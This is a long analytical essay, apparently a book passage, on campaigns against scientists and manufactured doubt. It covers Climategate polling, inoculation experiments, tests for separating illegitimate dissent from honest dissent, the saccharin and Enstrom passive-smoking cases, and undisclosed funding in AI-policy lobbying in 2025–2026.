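After the East Anglia emails were stolen in November 2009, millions of people heard climate scientists accused of fraud. In *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust*, Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2012) compared their survey of 2,164 Americans in the autumn of 2008 with their survey of another 1,001 about five weeks after the emails appeared. Between the two surveys, the share who said that global warming was happening fell from 71 to 57 per cent, and the share who trusted scientists as a source of information about it fell by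 nine points, to 74 per cent.

Only 29 per cent had heard of the emails, and about a quarter of all adults had followed the story even a little. Of those who followed it, 47 per cent said it had made them more certain that global warming was not happening, and 53 per cent said it had lowered their trust in climate scientists. The 47 per cent were about 12 per cent of all adults, so they could account for at most 12 points of the 14-point fall, and probably fewer, because many of them had probably never believed in global warming. Among those who followed the story, 80 per cent of conservatives reported losing trust, compared with 9 per cent of liberals.

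A survey taken after an event cannot by itself show what the event caused, because there is no comparison group that lived through the same months without it. Between the two surveys, unemployment rose from 6.6 per cent to about 10 per cent, which gave people more urgent worries. A new president took office, and television news covered climate change far less than in 2007. Asking people whether the emails changed their minds does not solve the problem, because someone who already distrusted climate scientists might name the emails just to justify that opinion.

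Part of the fall came before the theft. Leiserowitz and colleagues note that Gallup had already recorded a decline in the spring of 2009. Ipsos (2012) reported that belief in warming fell by about 10 points between 2007 and 2009, mostly among people who distrusted climate scientists. It linked the fall to an unusually cool 2008.

Researchers at Stanford University found almost no effect on trust. According to the Stanford Woods Institute, 68 per cent of Americans had at least moderate trust in scientists in 2008 and 70 per cent in 2009. The dates may explain much of the disagreement. Stanford and the Associated Press ran their poll in November 2009, when the story was just reaching the main newspapers and broadcasters. Leiserowitz and colleagues point to another poll, taken two weeks later with the same question, in which trust was 11 points lower.

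If the emails caused that drop, most of it seems to have been temporary. Stanford University's *Trust in Scientists* reports that in June 2010 only 9 per cent of Americans said the emails showed that climate scientists should not be trusted. Among those who remembered the story, 71 per cent could not recall any details. In Stanford's polls, the share of Americans with at least moderate trust in what scientists said about the environment was 72 per cent in 2006 and 74 per cent in 2020.

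Web searches fit the same pattern. Princeton University's *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (2014) describes research in which searches for "global warming hoax" were more common in the year before the emails appeared than in the year after. But people search for a phrase out of curiosity as well as belief. In *Climategate* (2013), Hulme is less sure that the effect faded and cites a large British survey taken 16 months after the theft.

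Average trust may also be the wrong measure, because the people who reported losing trust were mostly conservatives, whose votes matter a great deal to Republican politicians. In 2010 Senator James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, called for criminal investigations of 17 climate scientists. Still, the worst predictions did not come true. In 2009 one writer expected the Climategate emails to be the "final nail in the coffin" for climate science, but Raman and Pearce (2020), in *Learning the lessons of Climategate*, judged the outcome more mixed ten years later.

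### How often contrarians appear in the media

An accusation can lower trust only if people come across it. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019), in *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, compared how often 386 prominent contrarians and the 386 most-cited climate scientists appeared in about 100,000 English-language articles. The contrarians appeared in 26,072 articles, 49 per cent more than the scientists, who appeared in 17,530.

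In 30 mainstream outlets, the contrarians were only 1 per cent ahead. When Petersen and colleagues also left out the contrarians who had never published research on climate change, and compared the rest with an equal number of scientists, the scientists appeared in 38 per cent more mainstream articles. The contrarians' overall lead therefore came largely from people who were not scientists and from blogs and smaller sites. Even so, 1,619 mainstream articles is a lot of attention for a group whose research other scientists had cited far less.

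Judith Curry, who later wrote the Energy Department's climate report with four others, was on the list of contrarians. In *The latest travesty in ‘consensus enforcement’*, Curry (2019) objected that the list mixed scientists with politicians and journalists, and that it relied partly on DeSmog, a campaigning website. The list also included Scott Denning, a climate scientist who had gone to a contrarian conference to defend the IPCC's conclusions. Curry also complained that the researchers had removed some highly cited contrarians from the list of scientists.

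These are good objections. In *Addendum*, Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2020) explained that eight people had qualified for both lists, some only because they shared a surname with another researcher, and that moving them would not change the main findings. They called the different make-up of the two groups the study's most significant limitation. Another problem is that they picked the contrarians largely for their public activity and the scientists for their citations, so it is unsurprising that the contrarians had more media mentions and the scientists had more citations. They also counted every mention, including those in articles that criticised the person.

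The counts are useful as a rough description of where contrarians get attention. They cannot tell us whether any reader believed them.

### Warning people in advance

Psychologists have tried to protect audiences by warning them about a misleading technique before they encounter it. They call this inoculation because the warning includes a weakened example of the technique and explains what is wrong with it.

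Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, tested inoculation against two misleading techniques. In the first experiment, 714 Americans estimated what share of climate scientists agree that people are causing global warming. Those who read nothing beforehand gave an average of 69 per cent. Those who read a news article giving contrarians equal space gave an average of 63.5 per cent, an effect size of about 0.24. The average was 70 per cent among people who were warned about false balance before reading the article, with the tobacco industry as the example. It was 86 per cent among people who were told before reading the article that about 97 per cent of climate scientists agree.

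The second experiment had 392 participants and used a real petition in which about 31,000 Americans with science degrees reject human-caused warming. The signatories are about 0.3 per cent of American science graduates, and almost none are climate specialists. The petition mainly influenced people who strongly supported free markets, and a warning about fake experts removed the effect. The misleading text did not significantly lower trust in climate scientists in either experiment. People can apparently come to believe that scientists disagree without trusting them less, which is one reason to study attacks on evidence and attacks on people separately.

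van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017), in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, used the same petition with 2,167 people. A message about scientific agreement raised their estimates of it by about 20 points, but showing them the petition afterwards wiped out nearly all of the gain. A general warning preserved about a third of it, and a detailed rebuttal in advance about two thirds.

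A larger test, however, found that such warnings gave almost no protection. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, researchers gave 6,816 people one of six kinds of warning or none, then showed them misleading messages that had circulated in real life. One of the warnings concerned trust in scientists. The messages lowered belief in climate change by 0.16 standard deviations and positive feelings about climate action by 0.33. Participants read a series of messages on different themes, as they might online, while Cook and colleagues had matched each warning to a single technique.

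Some disputes went on for decades, so protection also has to last. *Counteracting climate denial*, a systematic review, reports that researchers usually give the warning immediately before people see the misleading text, and that evidence on longer periods is limited. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* cites one study in which the protection was still complete after a week. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory*, a 2025 paper by Maertens and colleagues, reports five experiments with 11,759 people. Written and video warnings could still work after a month, the effect of games faded sooner, and reminders helped people remember what they had learned.

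### Answering back

Scientists usually have to respond after the audience has heard the claim. Schmid and Betsch (2019), in *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions*, ran six experiments, mostly about vaccination, with 1,773 people. A vaccine opponent's arguments did the most harm when nobody answered them. An advocate could reduce the damage by giving the facts or by exposing the opponent's technique, and doing both was no better than doing one.

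*A call for immediate action to increase COVID-19 vaccination uptake* gives two ways to answer an opponent who says that vaccines should be 100 per cent safe. The advocate can describe how safe vaccines are, or point out that no medical product could meet that standard. The second answer would also have been a suitable reply to the aspirin industry's demand for better studies, because it draws attention to the standard of proof.

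The style of the answer seems to matter less than people might expect. *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* found that an advocate's rudeness made very little difference. Clarity did matter in *How do you argue with a science denial meme?* (Little and Sulik, 2025), which asked Americans to rate replies to a popular slogan against evolution. They rated plain explanations as easier to understand and more persuasive than witty analogies. But a person can rate a reply as persuasive without changing their mind.

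These rebuttals all answer claims about a subject, but an accusation against a person is harder to answer because the audience usually cannot check it. One of five short videos in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* teaches viewers to recognise personal attacks, and in experiments the videos made people better at spotting such techniques. This training could also lead viewers to dismiss valid charges. The tobacco industry's part in Peter Lee's paper on Japanese smokers was a good reason to re-examine his data, and someone trained to dismiss every personal charge would have ignored it.

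### Do attacks make scientists understate their findings?

Scientists may also change what they say to avoid attacks. Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues (2015) called this *seepage* and proposed that climate scientists had adopted some of their opponents' framing and begun to understate their own findings. A scientist whom critics call an alarmist may play down a result to avoid fitting the description. A noisy minority can make doubts look more common among colleagues than they are. Scientists who think contrarian arguments sway everyone else may start answering them on the contrarians' terms.

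Lewandowsky and colleagues' main example was the "pause" or "hiatus" in global warming. By 2006 contrarians were saying that warming had stopped in 1998, an exceptionally hot year. In 2013 the IPCC also wrote of a hiatus, and reported that the surface had warmed by 0.05 degrees a decade from 1998 to 2012, compared with 0.12 degrees from 1951 to 2012. Lewandowsky and colleagues saw the slowdown as an ordinary fluctuation that scientists would not have named if contrarians had not emphasized it so much.

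The word may well have come from the public argument, but scientists had their own reasons to ask why the surface was warming more slowly than most models had projected. In 2016 Fyfe and colleagues argued in *Making sense of the early-2000s warming slowdown* that the slowdown was real and worth explaining. Fyfe's co-authors included Benjamin Santer and Michael Mann, who were unlikely to borrow an idea from contrarians out of timidity.

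In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued more broadly that climate scientists tend to err on the side of less alarming predictions. For instance, sea level rose by about 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006, while the IPCC's central projection had been under 2 millimetres. But the IPCC's 2007 assessment erred in the other direction when it forecast that Himalayan glaciers were likely to disappear by 2035.

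Brysse and colleagues attributed scientists' understatement of dangers mainly to the norms of science, which reward restraint and make researchers demand more evidence for a dramatic result than for a dull one. If they are right, scientists would understate some dangers even if nobody attacked them. Scientists can also understate a danger because they don't know enough about it, as happened when ozone models failed to predict the Antarctic hole.

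Neither paper compares scientists who were attacked with similar ones who were not, or follows the same scientists before and after an attack, so neither can show that attacks are a cause. The IPCC became more confident with each assessment from 1995 to 2007, while contrarians were accusing its authors of fraud. That record is hard to reconcile with a strong version of seepage, although the IPCC might have been bolder still without the accusations.

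There is better evidence that attacks affect what scientists choose to study. In 2003 members of Congress and a conservative group criticised a list of federal health grants, many of them for research on sexual behaviour. The funding agency defended the grants and withdrew none. Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, surveyed 82 of the scientists involved. About half said they now kept controversial words out of their applications, and a quarter said they had dropped whole topics. About a tenth said the affair had made them more determined. The answers were self-reported, and scientists with the strongest feelings may have been the most likely to reply, but respondents did connect the changes to a particular attack.

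### How common harassment is

After the emails appeared, Phil Jones and Mann both received death threats, and Jones told a newspaper that he had considered suicide several times. *A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress* includes research in which climate scientists described public criticism as "relentless" and said they relied on graveyard humour to cope. These accounts show how bad harassment can be, but not how many scientists experience it.

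Surveys also have trouble measuring how common attacks are. For *In the line of fire* (2022), the journal *Science* contacted 9,585 researchers who had published on COVID-19. Only 510 replied, or about 5 per cent, and 38 per cent of those (194 people) reported at least one kind of attack, from insults to death threats. The true share among everyone contacted would be 2 per cent if none of the non-respondents had been attacked, and 97 per cent if all of them had. It is surely somewhere in between, but the survey does not show where. Researchers with attacks to report are more likely to answer, but those who have left the field or stopped reading messages from strangers are less likely to.

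*Nature* surveyed scientists who had spoken to the media about COVID-19, and 15 per cent of the 321 who replied had received death threats. Media organisations passed the questionnaire on to many of them, so there is no reliable response rate, and people who give interviews are more exposed than most of their colleagues. The campaign group Global Witness surveyed 468 climate scientists for *Global Hating* (2023), and 39 per cent reported online abuse connected with their work, rising to 73 per cent among those who appeared in the media at least once a month. This fits the idea that speaking publicly attracts abuse, although the respondents had chosen to take part and Global Witness campaigns against fossil fuel companies.

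None of these surveys could establish who was behind the abuse. Much of it probably comes from angry individuals. A company's campaign may have encouraged some of them, but a scientist who is threatened usually can't tell.

### Trust in 68 countries, and the delay in policy

*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 71,922 people conducted between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall. Oreskes was one of the many co-authors, so the result did not come from people inclined to play down the harm that campaigns do.

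The survey suggests that scientists are more vulnerable to attacks on their honesty than on their competence. Some 78 per cent of people considered scientists qualified to do important research, but only 57 per cent thought most scientists were honest. Barnes and colleagues found that only accusations about honesty and motives worked.

Attacks on scientists may have succeeded even though public trust in scientists is moderately high. Cologna and colleagues measured trust only once, so they could not tell whether it had fallen, or what it would have been without the campaigns of earlier decades. They also asked about scientists in general, and *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* warns against treating all scientific occupations alike. A person can trust scientists as a group and still believe that climate scientists are frauds, or that one particular toxicologist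 is, so a campaign against a named scientist can succeed without reducing trust in scientists generally.

Nobody has measured how long attacks on individuals have delayed any policy. The email affair may have contributed to the failure to reach a binding treaty at the Copenhagen summit, which opened a few weeks later. But the American climate bill had already stalled in the Senate during a fight over health care, and governments had disagreed for years about who should cut emissions. A small effect might still matter when a decision is as close as the 1984 vote on acid rain.

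The attack on Glantz's estimate of deaths from secondhand smoke came closest to having a measurable effect. The Environmental Protection Agency had included his figure for heart disease in a draft technical document. According to Landman and Glantz, the tobacco companies protested loudly, and the agency distanced itself from the figure and never published the document. Representative Thomas Bliley had also written to the head of the agency, naming Glantz and calling his claim "outlandish". The industry's political and administrative tactics together delayed the agency's main assessment by two and a half years, but Landman and Glantz do not estimate how much of that delay, if any, was due to the attacks on Glantz himself.

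## Telling manufactured doubt from honest dissent

An epidemiologist with no interest in selling cigarettes could have disputed Stanton Glantz's estimate of deaths from secondhand smoke in the same words as the tobacco companies. Knowing who paid for an objection helps less than people expect, because industry money does not make a finding false. In *How Industry Weaponizes Science and Sows Doubt to Serve Their Agenda*, a conversation with Galison, the historian Robert Proctor says that the cigarette companies' research council supported more than 7,000 published papers and that at least ten of the scientists it funded later won Nobel Prizes. Most scientific dissent also has no industrial sponsor, since researchers routinely dispute one another's results.

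People can also call someone a "merchant of doubt" to avoid an argument. Michael Siegel, a tobacco control researcher, testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities before he criticised anti-smoking groups for overstating the immediate effects of secondhand smoke on the heart. He recalls in *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects* that he was then accused of taking tobacco money and expelled from a campaigners' email list. Neither response addressed whether the groups' claims were accurate.

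### Dissent that damages science

According to the philosophers Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, a think tank called the American Enterprise Institute offered $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted the IPCC's 2007 assessment. They asked what could be wrong with this offer, and argued that neither seeking a particular result nor being motivated by ambition or money was enough to explain it. Scientists often seek a particular result, and this helps them persist with a promising theory. Ambition and money can draw some researchers to ideas that most of their colleagues neglect. Someone who cared only about money or politics would probably do worthless research, but outsiders can rarely prove that a scientist has no other motive, and some contrarians are sincere.

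Biddle and Leuschner start instead from inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. A company should demand stronger evidence that a drug has no serious side effects than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake about the drug would do more harm. The right standard of proof therefore depends partly on what an error would cost. They conclude that dissent from a hypothesis harms the growth of knowledge if all of these conditions hold:

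- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
- The dissenting research violates established standards in its field.
- The research protects producers from the risk of error at the public's expense.
- The risks to producers and to the public fall largely on different people.

Bisphenol A, a chemical in many plastics, resembles the hormone oestrogen. In one review, 90 per cent of government-funded studies of low doses found a link with harmful effects, and none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogen. An expert panel convened by a US government programme had advised researchers to choose animals that respond to the kind of chemical they are testing.

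The severity of the consequences can affect whether dissent slows science. A bad paper attacking Einstein's account of simultaneity would do physics little harm, because no powerful interest would promote it and no physicist would have to answer it before Congress. Climate scientists, by contrast, have had to answer the same objections repeatedly. The article *On epistemically detrimental dissent* puts more weight on publicity, arguing that the damage comes from skewed research that is effectively publicized.

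Biddle and Leuschner's main case shows how hard their conditions are to apply. They classify Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick's criticism of the hockey stick graph as biased research because, they say, the two men discarded a real pattern in the data as noise. Much of their account relies on Michael Mann's own book. They also write that the National Academy of Sciences vindicated Mann, but its panel had accepted McIntyre and McKitrick's point about his baseline, though it made little difference. Someone applying the four conditions in 2005 might have dismissed a correct criticism along with the incorrect ones.

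### Comparing the design with the claim

In a chapter of *Science and the Production of Ignorance* (Kourany and Carrier, 2020), the philosopher Martin Carrier offers a counterexample to Biddle and Leuschner. During the 2009 swine flu outbreak, European regulators approved two vaccines after less testing than usual, and German authorities took over most of the manufacturers' liability. The outbreak turned out to be mild, and the vaccination may have caused some cases of narcolepsy. The regulators departed from a standard and moved a serious risk from companies to the public, so all four conditions seem to hold. But they did so openly, to protect people from the disease.

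Breaking a standard can also improve research. The usual safety test for one kind of genetically modified maize used only the pure protein that the plant was engineered to produce, so a researcher who followed it could miss any other harmful effect of the modification.

Carrier's test is whether a study involves what he calls false advertising, meaning that its design does not suit the question the researchers claim to have answered. Using rats that barely respond to oestrogen helps avoid overestimating the danger of bisphenol A, but it is a poor way to find out whether the chemical is safe, which is what the researchers claimed to show. The vaccine regulators pass this test because they checked safety and effectiveness, though less strictly than usual.

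Miller's *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* describes an experiment on another modified maize that fails Carrier's test badly. In 2001 an industry researcher found that almost all the ladybirds that ate the maize had died after eight days. In a later experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the maize safe for ladybirds.

Carrier's test does not require guessing at motives, and it applies to research that reports a hazard as well as research that disputes one. He also applies it to a 2012 study that reported more cancer in rats fed genetically modified maize. Critics objected that the researchers had used too few rats, of a strain that often develops cancer anyway.

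But the test examines one study at a time, and most of the tobacco council's papers on genetics or viruses probably answered the questions they asked. As Galison and Proctor discuss, the bias was in the choice of topics, so it is visible only across the whole programme. Carrier's idea could be extended to cover this. The companies had promised research on smoking and then paid mostly for research on other topics. An outsider would have needed the full list of grants to notice the mismatch.

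### The case against any test

De Melo-Martín (2023), in *On the Harms of Agnotological Practices and How to Address Them*, accepts that industries have used science to create ignorance, but argues that nobody has found a way to recognise such research that is both reliable and quick enough to prevent the harm. The tobacco companies' motives are now well documented, though the evidence became public long after the damage was done.

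She developed the argument with another philosopher, Kristen Intemann. Miller summarises their objections to Biddle and Leuschner's test. The first is that the two sides in a dispute often disagree about whether anyone has broken a standard, because one group sees a signal where the other sees noise. The second is that people who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or that childhood vaccines are safe, threaten drug companies' profits rather than protect them. Biddle and Leuschner can reply that they never claimed to cover every harmful case, but their test is less useful if it misses two of the most harmful.

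De Melo-Martín also doubts that a test would help much, because all three ways of using it have problems:

- Scientists could examine suspect research more closely. This costs little if the research turns out to be sound, but it takes time and gives bad research more publicity.
- They could ignore it, but a well-funded sponsor would then spread its claims unanswered.
- Funders and journals could refuse it, but private money would keep it going, and the refusals would probably also fall on legitimate researchers who challenge common assumptions.

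*Fighting Doubt by Promoting Warranted Trust* (Intemann and de Melo-Martin, 2018) recommends focusing on giving the public good reasons to trust scientists instead of targeting dissenting views.

Carrier thinks the two philosophers are too generous to bad research. They had pointed out that Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent study linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism led other scientists to strengthen the evidence that vaccines are safe. Carrier replies that the tobacco campaign also prompted more research, so by their reasoning the campaign served the public. Vaccination rates fell after Wakefield's paper, and measles outbreaks followed.

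Miller tries to keep the idea of a test by proposing three replacement conditions. Under these, dissent is inappropriate if it was produced or adopted through a politically illegitimate process, if it distributes the risks of error unfairly, or if it relies on a standard of evidence that could not yield meaningful results. Miller leaves political debate to settle what is legitimate or fair, which brings back much of the disagreement the test was meant to resolve.

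De Melo-Martín makes a strong case against banning research but a weaker one against judging it. An editor or official has to decide how much weight to give a study long before historians can read the sponsor's files. She herself recommends rigorous scrutiny of tobacco companies' research because of their history. A fallible test is good enough for deciding which studies to examine more closely, since a mistake leads only to some extra checking.

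### Physicists who believed what they said

In a 2008 study, the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen traced the opposition to climate science of Frederick Seitz, William Nierenberg and Robert Jastrow, the founders of the George C. Marshall Institute, to the professional culture of the physicists who rose to prominence after the Second World War. These physicists had great prestige and easy access to government, and they tended to see technology, including nuclear power, as the main source of progress. Environmentalists distrusted that kind of progress, and newer fields were gaining influence at physicists' expense. Lahsen's explanation, which makes little reference to money, is that the three men were defending their idea of science and their own place in it.

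Lahsen's explanation fits well with the Cold War politics that Oreskes and Conway emphasise. R.J. Reynolds had also paid Seitz, but he could have taken the company's money and still believed what he said. If Lahsen is right, anyone looking for bad faith would find little of it in the three men, although the campaigns made good use of their reputations.

### Saccharin

A company can campaign against a warning out of self-interest and still be right. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin after Canadian researchers found bladder tumours in rats fed large amounts of it. A 1958 law prohibited food additives that caused cancer in animals. The Calorie Control Council, a trade group for makers of diet food and drink, advertised against the ban and ridiculed the dose, equivalent to a person drinking hundreds of cans of diet soda a day. Congress postponed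 the ban that November and required a warning label instead.

The joke about the dose was a poor argument, because toxicologists use high doses so that a small experiment can detect a danger. If a substance gave cancer to one person in 10,000, it would harm about 22,000 people in a country of 220 million, but a laboratory testing 100 rats at an equivalent dose would probably see no extra tumours.

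Later research gave a much better reason to doubt the warning. High doses of saccharin form particles in rats' urine that injure the bladder lining, but human urine has a different composition. Studies of people found no clear increase in bladder cancer. In 2000 the government took saccharin off its list of suspected human carcinogens, and Congress repealed the warning label.

The regulators acted reasonably on the evidence available in 1977, and the industry's advertisements made that evidence look sillier than it was. The advertisements may therefore count as manufactured doubt, even though their conclusion about people proved correct.

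### The passive smoking study of 2003

In May 2003, James Enstrom and Geoffrey Kabat reported in the *British Medical Journal* that they had found no significant link between passive smoking and deaths from tobacco-related diseases among Californians followed from 1960 to 1998. They concluded that passive smoking's link with heart disease and lung cancer might be considerably weaker than most people believed. The American Cancer Society had started the study in 1959. When a research programme funded by California's cigarette tax refused further support, Enstrom finished the work with money from the Center for Indoor Air Research, the tobacco industry body that had earlier featured in the plans for the Japanese study. Enstrom and Kabat described this history in the paper.

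The cancer society condemned the paper as a "Tobacco Industry Study" and part of an organised effort to confuse the public. It also objected on scientific grounds to the researchers' comparison of people married to smokers with people married to non-smokers because, it said, virtually everyone breathed other people's smoke in 1959.

Enstrom (2007) replied in *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research* with a 1999 survey. Among people who had never smoked and whose spouses had never smoked, 43.5 per cent of the men and 61.7 per cent of the women reported no regular exposure, so the society had exaggerated. But the same figures mean that more than half the men and 38 per cent of the women in the supposedly unexposed group had probably been regularly exposed. If living with a smoker raises the risk of lung cancer by 20 per cent, and this other exposure was just as harmful, the study would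 show an increase of only about 8 per cent for men and 11 per cent for women, which is easy to miss.

Enstrom points out that other studies also used a spouse's smoking to measure exposure. This weakness matters more for his study, which reported no effect, because it tends to hide one. Counting smokers' wives as nonsmokers when they secretly smoked can have the opposite result and create a false effect, so it was a better objection to Takeshi Hirayama's positive result in Japan.

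Enstrom also says his critics ran a coordinated campaign, and he has some evidence. Glantz emailed the cancer society's press release around the world before the journal's embargo ended and organised a press conference in Miami to "debunk" the study. According to Enstrom, the critics could not yet have read the full ten-page version. The journal's website received more than 150 responses, mostly negative, and by his count only about 3 per cent referred to the paper's data. The cancer society also quoted from his old correspondence with tobacco companies. The letters were relevant to his independence but could not show an error in the study. The journal's editor, Richard Smith, defended the decision to publish.

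Phillips (2007), in *Warning*, an editorial published with Enstrom's article, argues that critics used the funding as a pretext, since campaigners attacked Siegel just as fiercely although he had no tobacco funding. Phillips disclosed that the smokeless tobacco industry paid for part of his own research. This is a reason to check his argument but not to dismiss it, and his comparison with Siegel is fair. But the comparison does not answer the cancer society's objection about exposure, which would apply whoever had paid for the study.

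### Representative Grijalva's letters

In February 2015 newspapers reported that Willie Soon, a contrarian astrophysicist, had received more than $1.2 million from fossil fuel interests and had not disclosed this funding in many of his papers. Days later Raúl Grijalva, the senior Democrat on the House natural resources committee, wrote to seven universities about seven other academics, including Judith Curry and Roger Pielke Jr. He asked who had funded them and requested drafts of their testimony to Congress and correspondence about it.

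The American Meteorological Society objected that singling out researchers for their views sent a chilling message, and the American Geophysical Union also criticised the letters. Grijalva conceded that asking for correspondence was an overreach but still defended his questions about funding.

Congress has good reason to ask who pays its expert witnesses. But Grijalva had picked these seven because of what they said about climate change, much as Joe Barton had picked Mann and his colleagues ten years earlier. Pielke supported a carbon tax and accepted that people were warming the planet. A rule requiring every witness to disclose funding would have produced the same information without casting suspicion on anyone.

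### Five questions to ask of any dispute

These cases suggest five questions about how people behave in a dispute. The table applies them to the cigarette companies, Enstrom's study and the response to it.

| Question | Cigarette companies from 1954 | Enstrom and Kabat's study | The response to the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sponsor disclosed? | Openly for the research committee, but not for the front groups or some of the lawyers' work | Yes, in detail | The main critics used their own names |
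| Did the sponsor's private findings contradict its public claims? | Yes, over decades | Enstrom appears to believe his result | Phillips accuses the cancer society of ignoring some of its own data |
| Is the standard of proof applied evenly? | No: they rejected studies of people as uncontrolled and animal experiments as irrelevant to people | Partly: the study measured exposure as others had, but this made it likelier to miss an effect | Partly: the objection about exposure was sound but overstated |
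| Is the finding or the person the target? | Mostly findings, but also researchers such as Glantz | The finding | Both |
| Are apparently separate voices coordinated? | Yes, often secretly | Enstrom says the industry had no part in the work | To some extent, and fairly openly |

The cigarette companies' campaign is a clear case of manufactured doubt. Enstrom's study is a mixed case because it was openly funded research with a real weakness, and some critics attacked Enstrom as well as the weakness.

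The answers should not count equally. A sponsor that publicly makes claims that its own scientists have privately refuted is deceiving people, whereas allies who issue statements on the same day may only be well organised. Hidden coordination is more serious, because readers mistake one objection for several independent ones. Personal criticism is also sometimes justified, as it was over Peter Lee's paper on Japanese smokers.

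De Melo-Martín's point about timing still applies to the questions about private findings and secret coordination, because answering them usually requires documents that no outsider has seen. Until then the questions remain open, and missing documents should not count as proof of innocence or guilt. Anyone can check immediately whether a critic demands the same standard of proof from both sides, and whether the criticism concerns the data or the person who collected them.

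The five answers cannot establish whether a hazard is real. In 1977 they would have given people reason to distrust the saccharin advertisements, but only research on rats and people could show that the sweetener was not causing bladder cancer in humans. The answers also cannot settle what to do about a hazard that everyone accepts. De Melo-Martín cites a survey in which 77 per cent of Germans considered climate change a global emergency, but only 44 per cent fully agreed that each person was responsible and should behave in a climate-friendly way.

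## Paid campaigns and undisclosed sponsors in the AI debate

AI executives and investors began spending heavily on American elections in 2025, some to limit regulation and others to strengthen it. Both sides have paired super PACs with nonprofits that campaign on policy. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but the nonprofits usually do not have to name theirs. Outsiders can therefore see who paid for most of the election advertising, but often not who paid for the rest.

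### The money against strict regulation

The largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) lists its main donors from federal filings. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The network wants light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws. It has an arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans.

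The group called itself "a coalition of leading AI companies and innovators" at its launch, according to *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026). OpenAI says it has never funded the group and that the Brockmans donated as individuals. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, advised on setting up the group, but the company says he is no longer involved.

Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, ran a $10 million campaign with Leading the Future in 2025 for a federal law to override state AI laws. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* quotes a May 2026 text message in which the nonprofit's executive director, Nathan Leamer, wrote that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". Leamer later added that the corporate funders "all have a say". A spokesman for Leading the Future replied that none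 of its groups had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

Leamer may have been counting Brockman's gift to the super PAC as OpenAI's money. People in Washington seem to do the same, which would benefit OpenAI if it wants the influence without the responsibility. Only a list of Build American AI's donors could settle the matter, and the law doesn't require the group to publish one.

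In late March 2026, Taylor Budowich, a former deputy chief of staff in the Trump White House, announced a third group, Innovation Council Action, with a promised $100 million to promote the president's AI agenda. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, welcomed it. According to NBC News, the White House had been unhappy that AI donors were giving to Leading the Future, which also supported Democrats. Almost three months after the announcement, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no record of any election spending by the group, and its promotional video on YouTube had 15 views. A spokesperson said that earlier reports about the group's spending and structure remained accurate. As a nonprofit, the group could have spent money on other things without having to report it yet.

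### The money for stronger safeguards

Public First started a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it. This network also has an arm for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Much of its support comes from Anthropic, an AI company that competes with OpenAI and favours stricter rules. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that nobody spent it on elections. The condition is less strict than it sounds, because a group that receives money for one purpose can move its other funds elsewhere.

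The two networks are closer in size than their critics sometimes imply. Together they spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, and in the most expensive race Public First spent nearly twice as much as its rival. Public First has also been criticized for disclosing little about its donors, as Bloomberg (2026) noted in a May report on a complaint to the election commission about hidden payments in AI politics. The super PACs denied any wrongdoing.

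Philanthropists fund much of AI safety research, the study of how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Many of them belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it will do the most good. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico reported in 2024 that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, had received cryptocurrency worth more than $600 million from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin.

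The Future of Life Institute also pays online creators to make videos and other material about the dangers of AI, through a programme it advertises on its website. Although the programme is public, it is still up to each creator to tell viewers who paid. Viewers have as much reason to want that information when a video warns them about AI as when it reassures them.

### The Wire by Acutus

In April 2026, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, got an email from a reporter called Michael Chen. Chen wanted comment for an article about an AI bill in Tennessee, but he offered only a written interview and his questions were loaded. He said he worked for The Wire by Acutus, a news site that described its output as "independent reporting".

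Calvin forwarded the email to Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, a watchdog group that investigates AI companies. The group published the investigation that followed. It was not a neutral party, because OpenAI had earlier subpoenaed it and, according to Johnston, people linked to Leading the Future had used an anonymous account to attack him. But anyone with a browser could read much of the evidence in the site's own code.

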